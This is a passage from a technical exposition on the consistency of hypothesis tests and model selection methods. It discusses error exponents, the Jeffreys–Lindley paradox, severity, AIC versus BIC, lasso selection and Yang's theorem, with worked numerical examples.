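which has its minimum of about 0.9789 near z = 0.493. So ρ = −log 0.9789, or about 0.0213. The likelihood ratio exceeds 1 when more than 60.3% of the tosses are heads. With 100 tosses, the bound is 0.12, but the actual chances of error are only about 1.8% for the fair coin and 2.1% for the biased one. With 500 tosses, the bound is already about 0.00002.

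The Neyman–Pearson approach, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, fixes a low level and then looks for the test with the most power. If we keep the level fixed, the best achievable type II error for these two coins falls at the rate

½ log(0.5/0.7) + ½ log(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.0872.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fair coin from the biased one, which measures how fast evidence against the biased coin accumulates when the coin is fair. It is about four times the Chernoff index.

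In *An Optimal Property of the Likelihood Ratio Statistic*, R. R. Bahadur studied how fast the attained level, or p-value, falls when a given alternative is true. He proved that its exponential rate can't exceed the smallest divergence of that alternative from a distribution in the null, and that under further conditions the likelihood ratio test achieves this rate. The type I error can fall at the same rate if one holds the power at a fixed value below 1. When the null is a fair coin and the alternative is a bias of 0.7, the rate is 0.7 log 1.4 + 0.3 log 0.6, or about 0.0823.

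| Comparison | Held fixed | Tends to 0 | Best rate for biases 0.5 and 0.7 | Tosses that eventually divide the error by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman–Pearson | type I error | type II error | 0.0872 | 79 |
| Bahadur | power | type I error | 0.0823 | 84 |
| Chernoff | neither | both | 0.0213 | 324 |

The rate in the last row is lower because both errors are being reduced at once. In *Chernoff Efficiency and Deficiency*, Kallenberg (1982) draws the same contrast and calls Bahadur's treatment of the two errors unbalanced. Chernoff's rates also measure efficiency, since a test with half the rate of another needs about twice as many observations to match its errors. Kallenberg finds that in typical problems with multivariate exponential families, a broad class that includes the normal and binomial distributions, the likelihood ratio test needs at most on the order of log n more observations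 than the best possible test.

Li and colleagues extend the analysis to hypotheses that contain many distributions. If the two families stay a minimum distance apart and some technical conditions hold, the largest error probabilities fall at the rate set by the least distinguishable pair. If the families come arbitrarily close, as a fair coin and the set of all unfair coins do, the index ρ is 0. For a single bias at a small distance d from one half, ρ is about d²/2, or 0.0002 for a bias of 0.52 and 0.0000005 for 0.501. Both errors can still vanish for each unfair coin, but no single exponential rate holds for all of them.

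### The Jeffreys–Lindley conflict

Harold Jeffreys in 1939 and Dennis Lindley in 1957 described a case in which a 5% test rejects a null hypothesis that a Bayesian analysis of the same data strongly supports. A Bayes factor for the null is the probability (or density) of the data under the null divided by their probability under the alternative. When the alternative allows many parameter values, the probability of the data under it is an average over those values, weighted by a prior distribution.

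Suppose the data are n normal measurements with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean μ. The null hypothesis is μ = 0, and under the alternative μ has a standard normal prior. Let z be the sample mean times √n. A two-sided 5% test rejects the null when z is beyond ±1.96. The Bayes factor for the null is

B = √(n + 1) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)).

If we hold z at 1.96, the exponential factor hardly changes with n, but the square root keeps growing. The posterior probability of the null in the table assumes even prior odds. The last two columns give the value of z at which the Bayes factor equals 1 and the level of a test that rejects beyond that value.

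| n | Sample mean at z = 1.96 | Bayes factor for the null | Posterior probability of the null | z at which B = 1 | Level of that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.5 | 60% | 2.16 | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 14.7 | 94% | 3.04 | 0.24% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 146.5 | 99.3% | 3.72 | 0.02% |

The p-value is 0.05 in every row. With a million measurements, a sample mean of 0.00196 is somewhat far from 0 under the null, where it would typically be within 0.001. But the alternative spreads its probability over means from about −2 to 2 and puts very little of it near 0.002, so a sample mean close to that value is much more probable under the null.

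The last two columns relate this conflict to the choice of level. A test that rejects when the Bayes factor favours the alternative has a cut-off for z that grows like √(log n), and it is Chernoff-consistent in this problem. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) concludes that the bound for rejection cannot remain a constant multiple of the standard error as n increases. The conflict persists even at the stricter 0.5% level, since a result exactly at that level has a Bayes factor of about 19 in favour of the null when n is a million.

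*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) replies that z cannot remain at 1.96 as the sample grows if the null is false. With a true mean of 0.05, we would expect z to be about 0.5 after 100 measurements, 5 after 10,000 and 50 after a million. A z that stays near 1.96 is therefore evidence for the null, and the paper counts rejecting it as a type I error. This is correct for a fixed mean and a sample that grows without limit, but a scientist has one sample of a given size. With a million measurements and a true mean of 0.002, we should expect a z near 1.96.

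A second option is to change the prior. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that represent complete indifference to the sample size, so that the Bayes factor no longer depends on n. In the example, making the prior's standard deviation shrink in proportion to 1/√n has a similar effect. But if the Bayes factor depends only on z, any fixed threshold for it corresponds to a fixed cut-off for z, so the test again rejects a true null at the same rate however large n becomes.

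The choice of prior matters even when the sample is not enormous. If we widen the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10, a z of 1.96 with only 100 measurements gives a Bayes factor of 14.7 for the null, the same as with 10,000 measurements and the original prior. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) stresses less dramatic cases, where the penalty for spreading the prior is large and potentially arbitrary even if the Bayes factor still favours the alternative. The limiting behaviour depends less on the prior. According to *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013), the Bayes factor for the null tends to infinity as the sample grows at a fixed z, for almost any prior.

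The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, objects to the prior itself. Putting a lump of probability, often one half, on exactly μ = 0 and spreading the rest thinly makes it easy to find evidence for the null, which she regards as a loss of control over type II errors. If the true mean is 0.02 and n is 10,000, the 5% test rejects the null about 52% of the time, while the test that rejects when B is below 1 does so only about 15% of the time. Mayo also notes that the result depends on which alternative is compared with the null. If the alternative is the single value that fits the data best, a z of 1.96 favours it by a factor of about 6.8 at every sample size. That comparison is biased towards the alternative, because we pick it after seeing the data and it can never fit worse than the null.

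Much of the disagreement depends on whether the point null might be exactly true. Jeffreys wanted a well-supported scientific law to be able to earn a high probability, and the lump of prior probability on the null makes that possible. Mayo says that error statisticians (her term for those who judge evidence by a method's error probabilities) use a point null only as a reference value, and that a two-sided test combines two one-sided tests. If no coin is exactly fair, rejecting fairness is never a type I error, and a shrinking significance level only delays the right answer. But then we could reject fairness without tossing the coin, and the useful question would be how far the chance of heads is from one half, and in which direction.

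### Large samples and the size of an effect

The econometrician Aris Spanos (2023) takes up that question in *Revisiting the ‘spurious significance’ associated with large data*. In one of his examples, 100 observations have a mean of 2.317 and a standard deviation of 1.941, and the null hypothesis is that the true mean is at most 2. The one-sided p-value is 0.053, so a 5% test does not reject. If the sample mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the p-value would be 0.024 with 150 observations and 0.00000015 with 1,000.

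A common response is to lower the level by a rule of thumb. Spanos discusses a proposal by the statistician I. J. Good to standardise every p-value to a sample of 100 by replacing p with the smaller of 0.5 and p × √(n/100). Rejecting when the standardised value is at most 0.05 means using a level of 0.5/√n, which is 5% at 100 observations, 0.5% at 10,000 and 0.05% at a million. In the normal example this test is Chernoff-consistent, and its levels are fairly close to those of the Bayes factor. Spanos accepts that such rules help against oversensitive tests but finds them ad hoc, and in practice the p-value will be close to 0 beyond about 100,000 observations anyway.

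His own remedy is severity, a measure he and Mayo developed. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. For the claim that a mean exceeds μ₁, the severity is the probability of a sample mean no larger than the observed one, calculated as if the true mean were μ₁.

Equally significant results support smaller effects in larger samples. In Mayo's example, 100 temperature readings have a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error is 1. The null is that the mean temperature is at most 150 degrees, and the sample mean is 152. The claim that the mean exceeds 150 passes with severity 0.98, the claim that it exceeds 151 with 0.84, and the claim that it exceeds 153 with only 0.16. With 10,000 readings, the standard error would be 0.1, and a sample mean of 150.2 would be equally significant. The claim that the mean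 exceeds 151 would then have a severity of practically 0, and the claim that it exceeds 150.1 would have a severity of 0.84.

Spanos applies this to a published regression with 24,732,966 observations, in which a coefficient of 0.004 with a standard error of 0.002 counted as significant at 5%. At a severity of 0.977, the data support only the claim that the coefficient is barely above 0. *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem* (Spanos, 2023) also uses severity to turn an acceptance or rejection into evidence about particular values. The mistake in such cases is to read a small p-value as evidence of a large effect. Calling the results "spurious" can mislead, because if the model is correct and the null true, a 5% test makes a false rejection no more often with 25 million observations than with 100.

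If the model is wrong, more data can make false rejections more common. Spanos reports a simulation with 10,000 replications in which the fitted regression left out a time trend. Tests at a nominal 5% level rejected the true intercept 77% of the time with 50 observations and 97% with 100. They rejected the true slope practically every time, and its average t-statistic, which measures distance from the null in standard errors, rose from 35 to 100. No significance level that anyone would choose in practice prevents such errors.

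### Does severity converge?

The philosopher Clark Glymour shows in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* that severity does not improve with sample size as power does. Power uses a fixed cut-off, and under any given alternative the distribution of the test statistic moves past it as the sample grows. Severity uses the observed result as its cut-off. Suppose we assess the claim "the mean exceeds μ₁" when the true mean is exactly μ₁. The observed result then comes from the same distribution that we use to calculate the severity, so the cut-off moves with that distribution. As a result, the severity of the claim is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every sample size, just as a p-value is under a true point null.

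Suppose someone accepts a claim whenever its severity exceeds 0.95. If the true mean is exactly μ₁, they will wrongly accept "the mean exceeds μ₁" 5% of the time, whether they have 100 observations or a million. Glymour argues that to get rid of this error, the threshold λₙ must rise towards 1 as n grows, which is equivalent to letting the level of a test fall to 0. With a suitable λₙ, the procedure is pointwise consistent but not necessarily uniformly consistent.

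In the normal case with a known standard deviation, uniformity seems to fail because true claims are hard to accept when the true mean is close to μ₁. Glymour instead explains the failure by saying that λₙ must approach 1 faster when μ₁ is close to the null value. But the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 1 − λₙ whatever μ₁ is, so that error already vanishes uniformly, and raising λₙ faster makes true claims even harder to accept. Take the temperature example with λₙ = 1 − 1/n, and suppose the true mean exceeds μ₁ by one degree. The true claim passes about 9% of the time with 100 readings, 53% with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000. If the true mean exceeds μ₁ by only a tenth of a degree, the claim passes less than 1% of the time even with 10,000 readings. As with the fair coin, no choice of λₙ gives uniform consistency unless the assumptions leave a gap around μ₁.

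How damaging this is depends on what severity is for. Mayo treats good long-run performance as necessary for severity but not sufficient, and wants the measure to assess a particular claim using particular data. Spanos's calculations also include upper limits that do converge. In his example with a sample mean of 2.317, the upper limit that passes with severity 0.8 is 2.481 with 100 observations, 2.369 with 1,000 and 2.321 with 200,000, if the estimates stay the same. In general, such a limit converges to the true mean, so it is a consistent estimator. But the claim that the true mean lies below the limit is false in about 20% of samples, however large they are, because the gap between the limit and the sample mean shrinks at the same rate as the sample mean's typical error.

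## When is a method for choosing among models consistent?

A statistical model is a set of possible distributions, for example all exponential distributions, one for each mean. A model selection method uses the data to pick one model from a list of candidates. In the simplest case the candidates are separate, meaning that no distribution belongs to more than one of them. The waiting times between phone calls, say, might follow either an exponential or a log-normal distribution, with unknown parameters. If the background assumptions guarantee that one candidate contains the true distribution, that candidate is the true model, and a selection method is consistent if:

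For every possible distribution P, the probability under P of selecting the true model → 1 as n → ∞.

Candidates are often nested, meaning that the smaller models are special cases of the larger ones. A straight line is a quadratic curve whose x² coefficient is 0, so if the true relation is a straight line, both the linear and quadratic models contain it. The target is then the smallest model that contains the true distribution. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, illustrate this with polynomials up to some maximum degree. If the true curve is a polynomial of lower degree, several candidates contain it, and the target is the one with the lowest degree. If the true curve is eˣ, no candidate contains it, so the definition of consistency does not apply.

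For two nested models, selection consistency is equivalent to Chernoff-consistency. Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, state it as two conditions: the probability of selecting the larger model must tend to 0 if the smaller one is true, and to 1 otherwise. Chernoff-consistency places the same conditions on the two errors of a test whose null hypothesis is the smaller model. For a coin, choosing between the model "θ = 0.5" and the model "θ is anything from 0 to 1" is the same problem as testing whether the coin is fair. With more than two candidate models, a method can overfit by including superfluous parameters, underfit by leaving out real ones, or do both at once, and the total probability of all these errors must tend to 0.

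### Three criteria and their penalties

A larger nested model always fits the data at least as well as a smaller one, so choosing the best fit would nearly always mean choosing the largest model. Information criteria add a penalty for each parameter. Let ℓ be the log-likelihood of the data at the best-fitting parameter values, and d the number of free parameters. The three best-known criteria select the model with the lowest value of

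AIC = −2ℓ + 2d,

BIC = −2ℓ + d log n,

HQ = −2ℓ + 2cd log log n, with c > 1.

Hirotugu Akaike designed the first, the Akaike information criterion, to estimate how well a fitted model would predict new data. The second, Gideon Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC), approximates comparing the models by Bayes factors. The factor √(n + 1) in the Bayes factor for a normal mean has the same source as BIC's penalty, since twice its logarithm is about log n. E. J. Hannan and B. G. Quinn devised the third to choose the order of a time series model.

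Suppose the smaller of two nested models is true and the larger has one extra parameter. By a theorem of Samuel Wilks, twice the gain in log-likelihood from the superfluous parameter approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, in large samples and under standard regularity conditions. This is the distribution of Z², where Z is a standard normal variable. If the extra parameter costs λ, the criterion overfits with probability

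P(Z² > λ) = P(|Z| > √λ).

For AIC, λ is 2, so the probability is P(|Z| > 1.414), or about 15.7%, and it stays there. BIC's λ is log n.

| n | AIC | HQ, with c just above 1 | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.7% | 8% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 15.7% | 3.5% | 0.24% |
| 1,000,000 | 15.7% | 2.2% | 0.02% |

AIC thus behaves like a test that has a fixed asymptotic level of 15.7% and is consistent in power, while BIC is Chernoff-consistent. BIC's chances of overfitting are almost the same as the levels of the Bayes factor test for a normal mean. As usual, a lower chance of overfitting comes with less power. After 10,000 tosses of a coin with bias 0.51, AIC selects the model with a free bias about 72% of the time and BIC about 15%.

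The more irrelevant parameters there are, the more likely AIC is to include at least one. With ten irrelevant variables that are uncorrelated with each other, and a separate decision on each, AIC leaves out all ten about 18% of the time. With 10,000 observations, BIC leaves out all ten about 98% of the time.

### How fast the penalty may grow

Let each parameter cost λₙ. For a fixed, finite list of nested models and under the usual regularity conditions, the criterion is consistent if

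λₙ → ∞ and λₙ/n → 0.

The first condition prevents overfitting, because the gain from superfluous parameters has a stable chi-squared distribution, and a penalty that grows without bound exceeds that gain with probability approaching 1. The second prevents underfitting. If a model lacks a necessary parameter, its average log-likelihood per observation falls short by some amount D > 0, so its −2ℓ is higher by about 2nD. A penalty that grows more slowly than n eventually becomes too small to offset this. If a coin has bias 0.51, D is about 0.0002 for the fair-coin model. The free-bias model then has about an even chance of selection when 0.0004n equals the penalty, at about 5,000 tosses for AIC and 25,000 for BIC.

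These conditions restate the earlier ones on the cut-off of a fairness test. A penalty of λₙ corresponds approximately to rejecting fairness when the frequency of heads differs from one half by more than ½√(λₙ/n). BIC's cut-off is therefore ½√(log n/n), and the slow n^(−1/4) cut-off corresponds to a penalty of 4√n. With 10,000 tosses, that penalty is 400, compared with 9.2 for BIC.

The Hannan–Quinn penalty is close to the smallest that gives almost sure consistency, meaning that the method eventually settles on the true model for good. *Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) reports that penalties of 2 log log n per parameter or less do not achieve this when choosing the order of a time series. This is again because of the law of the iterated logarithm: as the sample grows indefinitely, the gain from a superfluous parameter keeps returning to about that size. Almost sure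 consistency does not ensure a low error rate in samples of ordinary size, though. With c just above 1, the chance of including one superfluous parameter falls below 1% only at around a trillion observations.

Cross-validation has no explicit penalty. It fits each model to part of the data, measures its prediction errors on the rest, and usually averages over many splits. But Ding and colleagues cite a result that, for regression and under some assumptions, holding out v of the n observations is asymptotically equivalent to a penalty of

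n/(n − v) + 1.

Cross-validation that leaves out one observation at a time gives a penalty of about 2, the same as AIC. Holding out half the data raises the penalty to 3, but the chance of including one superfluous parameter is still about 8%. Cross-validation is consistent only if the training set grows without limit while its share of the data shrinks to zero. With 10,000 observations, for example, training on 1,000 and validating on 9,000 gives a penalty of 11 and reduces the chance of overfitting to about 0.1%.

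Adding training data can make cross-validation worse at choosing the correct model, even when the validation set grows by the same amount. Ding and colleagues show this in a simulation in which the response depends on two variables and the larger of two models adds a third, irrelevant one. With 100 observations, 20 of them for training, cross-validation favoured the correct model in 98.3% of 1,000 runs. They then added data equally to the two parts, and with 220 observations for training and 280 for validation the figure fell to 92.5%. The extra training data brings the estimated coefficient of the irrelevant variable so close to zero that the two models predict almost equally well, and the larger validation set does not make up for the smaller difference.

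### Many candidate variables

The argument for BIC assumes a fixed list of models. But p candidate variables give 2^p possible models, and p may grow with the sample size n or exceed it. Suppose all the variables are irrelevant and uncorrelated, and the noise is normal with known variance. With 10,000 observations and 1,000 variables, BIC includes each variable with probability 0.24%, so it includes 2.4 of them on average and has only a 9% chance of leaving them all out. The probability that BIC includes a given irrelevant variable falls roughly as 0.8/√(n log n), so if p equals n, the expected number of false inclusions grows without limit.

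One remedy is to make the penalty depend on the number of models as well as their size. With a penalty of log n + 2 log p per variable, the chance of any false inclusion in this example falls to about 0.2%. Zhang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *A Unified Descriptive-Complexity Framework for Model Selection under Correlated Designs*, develop this idea for general lists of models. They give each model S a code length C(S) and require the sum of e^(−C(S)) over all models to be at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so only a few models can have short codes. For instance, a subset of s variables can have a code length of log(p + 1) plus the logarithm of the number of subsets of that size. Their criterion adds a multiple of the code length (or of a power of it, if the noise has heavier tails than the normal distribution) to a penalty on the number of variables. They prove that the criterion is consistent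 even when the variables are strongly correlated, provided that models omitting relevant variables leave enough of the signal unexplained.

Searching all the subsets is a separate difficulty. Thirty variables already give over a billion of them. The lasso, a popular way around the search, chooses the regression coefficients b that minimize

(sum of squared residuals) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of b).

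The lasso penalty sets many coefficients to exactly 0, and the selected model consists of the remaining variables. This model is fast to compute, but *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) shows that for some correlations among the variables, the lasso selects the wrong model however much data there is.

Their irrepresentable condition determines when this happens. It involves regressing each irrelevant variable on all the relevant ones, multiplying each coefficient by the sign (+1 or −1) of the corresponding relevant variable's true effect, and adding up the results. The absolute value of this sum must be below 1 for every irrelevant variable. Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed list of variables, this condition is necessary and sufficient for some choice of λ to make selection consistent, up to a technicality about sums that approach 1 in the limit.

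Suppose there are two relevant variables, uncorrelated with each other, and one irrelevant variable whose correlation with each of them is 0.6. All three have the same variance, so regressing the irrelevant variable on the relevant ones gives two coefficients of 0.6. If the two true effects have the same sign, the sum is 1.2 and the lasso fails. If they have opposite signs, the sum is 0 and the lasso can succeed. The lasso fails in the first case because it shrinks the coefficients of the relevant variables towards 0. This leaves part of their effect in the residuals, and the irrelevant variable is correlated with that part. A variable enters the model when its product with the residuals exceeds a threshold proportional to λ, and the leftover effect alone pushes the product to 1.2 times the threshold. Changing λ does not help, because the leftover effect and the threshold change in the same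 proportion.

When the condition holds by some margin, the lasso can be consistent even with a very long list of candidate variables. With normal noise, Zhao and Yu allow the number of variables to grow nearly exponentially with n, if the number of relevant ones grows slowly enough and their coefficients don't shrink too fast.

Gao and Aragam (2025), in *Optimality and computational barriers in variable selection under dependence*, ask how much data any method would need. They study regressions in which s of p variables matter and the noise is normal with variance σ². Let b be the smallest nonzero coefficient in absolute value, and let ω measure how much variation the variables in one candidate subset retain after those in another have explained what they can. Up to constants and a factor of log s, the required sample size is the larger of

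log p/(ωb²/σ²) and log(number of ways to choose s variables from p − s).

Going from a thousand to a million variables only doubles log p, but halving the smallest coefficient quadruples the first term. If every pair of variables has correlation 0.9, ω is about 0.1, and the first term is ten times as large as it would be without correlation. Searching all subsets of the right size achieves this sample size, and so does a penalized search when only an upper bound on s is known. But the best penalty in their proof is ¼ωb² per variable, which depends on quantities a researcher rarely knows. They leave open whether a method that doesn't use those quantities can do as well.

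Their guarantee is uniform, meaning that the same sample size works for all coefficients of at least b. This is possible only because the assumptions leave a gap between 0 and b, as with a coin whose bias can only be 0.5 or 0.7. They also prove, under a standard conjecture about computational complexity, that no polynomial-time method can match subset search when the variables are strongly correlated. *Conjugate priors for Bayesian Variable Selection in exponential family Generalized Linear Models* (2026) assumes a similar gap between 0 and the nonzero coefficients. It proves that the posterior probability of the true set of variables tends to 1 almost surely, provided the number of variables does not grow too fast.

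### What if no candidate is true?

Few people believe that a regression with six variables is exactly true. If every candidate is false, a guarantee of finding the true one seems irrelevant, and the sensible aim may be to predict well. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued for this in a 1994 paper on curve fitting. They used Akaike's work to explain why simplicity matters in science without assuming that nature is simple. A curve with many adjustable parameters fits accidental features of the data, so it predicts new data worse than its fit suggests, and AIC corrects for this.

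Critics objected that AIC is statistically inconsistent, but the objection is weaker than it sounds for Forster and Sober's purpose. When AIC includes a superfluous parameter, the larger model is also true, and the estimate of that parameter tends to its correct value of 0. If AIC picks the free-bias model for a fair coin after 10,000 tosses, the estimated bias is usually within 0.02 of one half. The estimated distribution therefore converges to the true one, even though the choice of model does not converge. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, note that criteria such as AIC, though often inconsistent, typically predict better than consistent ones, especially when the candidates can only approximate the truth. The objection does have force against someone who treats AIC's choice as evidence that a variable matters.

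*Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning* (Lin 2024) treats model selection for prediction as estimating each model's expected predictive accuracy. Akaike proved that AIC is asymptotically unbiased, which means that the average of its estimates converges to the right value. This is weaker than consistency, because the individual estimates might remain spread out. Recent theorems show that K-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into K parts and holds out each in turn, gives consistent estimates of predictive accuracy for a broad range of models. Consistent estimates don't guarantee consistent selection, because the true model and an overfitted one approach the same accuracy as n grows, so even increasingly precise estimates can often rank them wrongly.

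Simulations by Ding and colleagues show how much the choice of criterion can affect prediction. They generated time series of 500 values and fitted autoregressions, which predict each value from a number of preceding ones, called the order. They measured efficiency as the best candidate's prediction error divided by the selected model's, after subtracting from both the noise that no model can predict. When the true order was 3, the average efficiency was 0.78 for AIC and 0.99 for BIC. When the series came from a process that no finite autoregression describes exactly, it was 0.77 for AIC and 0.56 for BIC. The third process was an autoregression of order 10. AIC again did better, by 0.71 to 0.55, even though the candidates included the true model. With only 500 values, estimating all ten coefficients adds more error than it removes, so the true model is not the best one for prediction.

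One reply to the objection is to make the target the best approximation, meaning the candidate that contains the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If one candidate is strictly closer than the rest, its advantage in log-likelihood grows in proportion to n, and both AIC and BIC will eventually select it. If nested candidates are equally close, the target is the smallest of them, and the penalty has to grow with n. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves a result of this kind for exploratory factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden factors. The proof does not extend to AIC, because AIC's penalty for each superfluous factor does not grow with n, while the bound on the gain in fit from such factors grows like log log n.

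However, the best approximation is not always the best predictor. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* constructs pairs of false regression models whose likelihood ratio stays bounded in probability as the data accumulate. BIC then selects the model with fewer parameters with probability tending to 1, although the larger model predicts new data better. There may also be no fixed model to converge to. If the truth is eˣ and the candidates are polynomials, each higher degree comes closer to the truth, but the degree that predicts best rises with the sample size.

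Ding and colleagues answer that a stable parametric model can often stand in for the truth, and that this idealization is no worse than others in statistical theory. They give the example of medical researchers who must decide which genes to study further in costly experiments. AIC may select many genes with effects too small to confirm in a follow-up study, and BIC gives more protection against this. The example supports a heavy penalty at the researchers' actual sample size. It would support consistency itself only if the irrelevant genes had effects of exactly 0, or so close to 0 that researchers could not detect them with any realistic sample.

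### Yang's theorem

AIC and BIC have different strengths, so statisticians looked for a criterion that combines them. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared*, proved that in one important sense no criterion can, because any consistent criterion must have a suboptimal worst-case rate of convergence when used to estimate a regression function.

We can see why by estimating a normal mean. Suppose we have n measurements with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean μ. The smaller model has μ = 0 and the larger allows any μ. We estimate μ by 0 if we select the smaller model and by the sample mean if we select the larger. We judge the estimate by n times its average squared error. If we always select the larger model, this quantity is exactly 1 for every μ, and no estimator has a smaller worst-case value. A method is minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case value stays within a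 constant factor of this best value as n grows.

| n | AIC, μ = 0 | AIC, worst μ | BIC, μ = 0 | BIC, worst μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 0.027 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 0.003 | 7.7 |

BIC is far more accurate than AIC if the mean is exactly 0, but its worst case deteriorates without limit. Every consistent selector has this problem, and the proof takes four steps.

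1. If a selector is consistent, its probability of choosing the larger model when μ = 0 tends to 0. Let tₙ be the cut-off that a standard normal variable exceeds with exactly that probability. Then tₙ → ∞.
2. Compare the selector with the test that rejects μ = 0 when the sample mean times √n exceeds tₙ. The two have the same type I error probability, and no selector with that probability has more power against any μ > 0 than this test.
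3. Now let μ = tₙ/(2√n). The power of the test is P(Z > tₙ/2), which tends to 0. So the selector almost always chooses the smaller model and estimates μ as 0.
4. The squared error is then μ², and n times that is tₙ²/4, which grows without limit.

Yang also proved that Bayesian model averaging, which weights the models' predictions by their posterior probabilities, cannot be minimax-rate optimal for this task. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) extends the result to deciding whether data come from one population or a mixture of two, where the worst-case error of a consistent selector also exceeds the best possible one by an unbounded factor.

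Casella and Consonni reply that the proof depends on extreme cases. It uses a mean that changes with n and shrinks so slowly that a test designed for that sequence of means could distinguish them from 0 with both error probabilities tending to 0. If the mean exceeded tₙ/√n by any fixed percentage, the selector would choose the larger model with probability tending to 1. They propose excluding such sequences when judging a selector, and show that consistency and the optimal rate are then compatible.

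For any fixed mean, BIC's disadvantage eventually disappears as the sample grows, but a researcher has only one sample and doesn't know the mean. With 10,000 measurements, BIC's average squared error is at least twice that of the larger model whenever the mean lies between about 0.014 and 0.046 standard deviations. Most researchers don't have the background knowledge to rule out this range. Someone who wants the smallest adequate model may still accept the larger error, as Ding and colleagues do, because guarding against the worst case means keeping variables of little use.

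### Combining the two criteria

Yang's theorem concerns a uniform standard, the worst case over all distributions at each sample size. A consistent method can still meet a pointwise standard for prediction, such as asymptotic efficiency. A method is asymptotically efficient if, for each fixed true distribution, the prediction error of its selected model approaches that of the best candidate, again after subtracting the unavoidable noise. AIC is efficient when no candidate is true, and BIC is efficient when one is. *Parametric or nonparametric* (2012) describes a way to infer from the data which case holds and then apply the appropriate criterion, which gives efficiency in both.

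The bridge criterion works in one step. It considers only models no larger than AIC's choice and gives a model with d parameters the penalty

n^(2/3) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d).

The method penalizes the first few parameters heavily, so it selects a small true model as BIC would, but the penalty on later parameters becomes small if the data keep supporting larger models. In the simulations with 500 values, its efficiency was 0.93 when the true order was 3, 0.76 when no candidate was true and 0.67 when the true order was 10, never far below that of the better of AIC and BIC.

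Van Erven and colleagues attribute the slow convergence of Bayesian methods to what they call the catch-up phenomenon. They used two simple models to predict the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, the first from the previous character and the second from the previous two. The first model predicted better for about 100,000 characters, by which point its accumulated prediction error was some 40,000 bits lower. The second model predicted better from then on, but it needed until about character 310,000 to make up the difference. Bayesian averaging weights models by their whole record, so it kept relying on the first model for about 210,000 characters after the second had become better. Their switch distribution puts prior probability on sequences of models, such as "the first until some point, then the second", and changes to the second model almost as soon as that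 model starts predicting better.

Selection with the switch distribution is provably consistent, and its predictions provably achieve optimal rates under broad conditions. This does not contradict Yang's theorem, because the general results on rates average the errors over all sample sizes up to n, while in Yang's theorem the worst distribution is chosen separately for each n. A mean that makes selection unreliable at one sample size stops doing so at larger ones.

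*Minimax rates without the fixed sample size assumption* (2020) redefines the worst case to cover the sample size as well as the unknown parameters. Under this definition, the optimal rate for the squared error in problems like the normal mean is (log log n)/n instead of 1/n, and the switch distribution achieves it while remaining consistent. BIC still misses the optimal rate, at (log n)/n, and AIC is still inconsistent. The extra factor of log log n is small. At a million observations it is about 2.6, while log n is 13.8. The paper's reason for the new definition is that statisticians often do not control n. Yang's conflict remains for researchers who fix the sample size in advance.

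## For which questions does a convergent method exist?

Some questions have no Chernoff-consistent test. For a coin, an exact condition determines which questions have one, and the theory for other kinds of data builds on that condition.

### Two hypotheses about a coin

The condition depends on the rejection probability Rₙ(θ) being continuous in the bias θ. For a given n, Rₙ(θ) is a polynomial in θ, so if a sequence of biases tends to θ, their rejection probabilities tend to Rₙ(θ).

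A set of biases is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. (If the background assumptions exclude some biases, only limits inside the parameter space count.) The set containing only 0.5 is closed, and so is the interval from 0 to 0.5 with its endpoints. The set of biases above 0.5 is not closed, because it contains 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on but not their limit, 0.5. It is still a countable union of closed sets, namely the interval from 0.51 to 1, the interval from 0.501 to 1, and so on. "Countable" means that we can number the sets in the union 1, 2, 3 and so on, whether there are finitely or infinitely many.

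A Chernoff-consistent test of two rival hypotheses about the bias exists exactly when each hypothesis is a countable union of closed sets.

To build the test, list the closed sets alternately: one from the null, one from the alternative, the next from the null, and so on. After n tosses, go down the list to the first set that contains a bias within n^(−1/4) of the observed frequency f, and answer with the hypothesis that this set belongs to. (If no set comes that close, either answer will do.)

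Suppose the true bias is θ, and C is the first set in the list that contains it. Only finitely many sets come before C, and each is closed and does not contain θ, so the smallest distance d from θ to any of them is positive. With probability tending to 1, f is within n^(−1/4) of θ and so close enough to C. When that happens and n exceeds 16/d⁴, f is too far from every earlier set, so the answer is correct. If "fair" is the null and comes first in the list, this test is the n^(−1/4) rule for a fair coin.

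For the other direction, suppose we have a Chernoff-consistent test. For each m, the set of biases for which Rₙ(θ) ≥ 1/2 at every sample size n ≥ m is closed, because Rₙ is continuous and so, if it is at least 1/2 along a convergent sequence of biases, it is at least 1/2 at the limit. Every bias in the alternative belongs to one of these sets, because its rejection probability tends to 1, and no bias in the null does, because its rejection probability tends to 0. The alternative is therefore the union of these closed sets over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The same argument with Rₙ(θ) ≤ 1/2 shows that the null is also a countable union of closed sets.

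### Is the bias rational?

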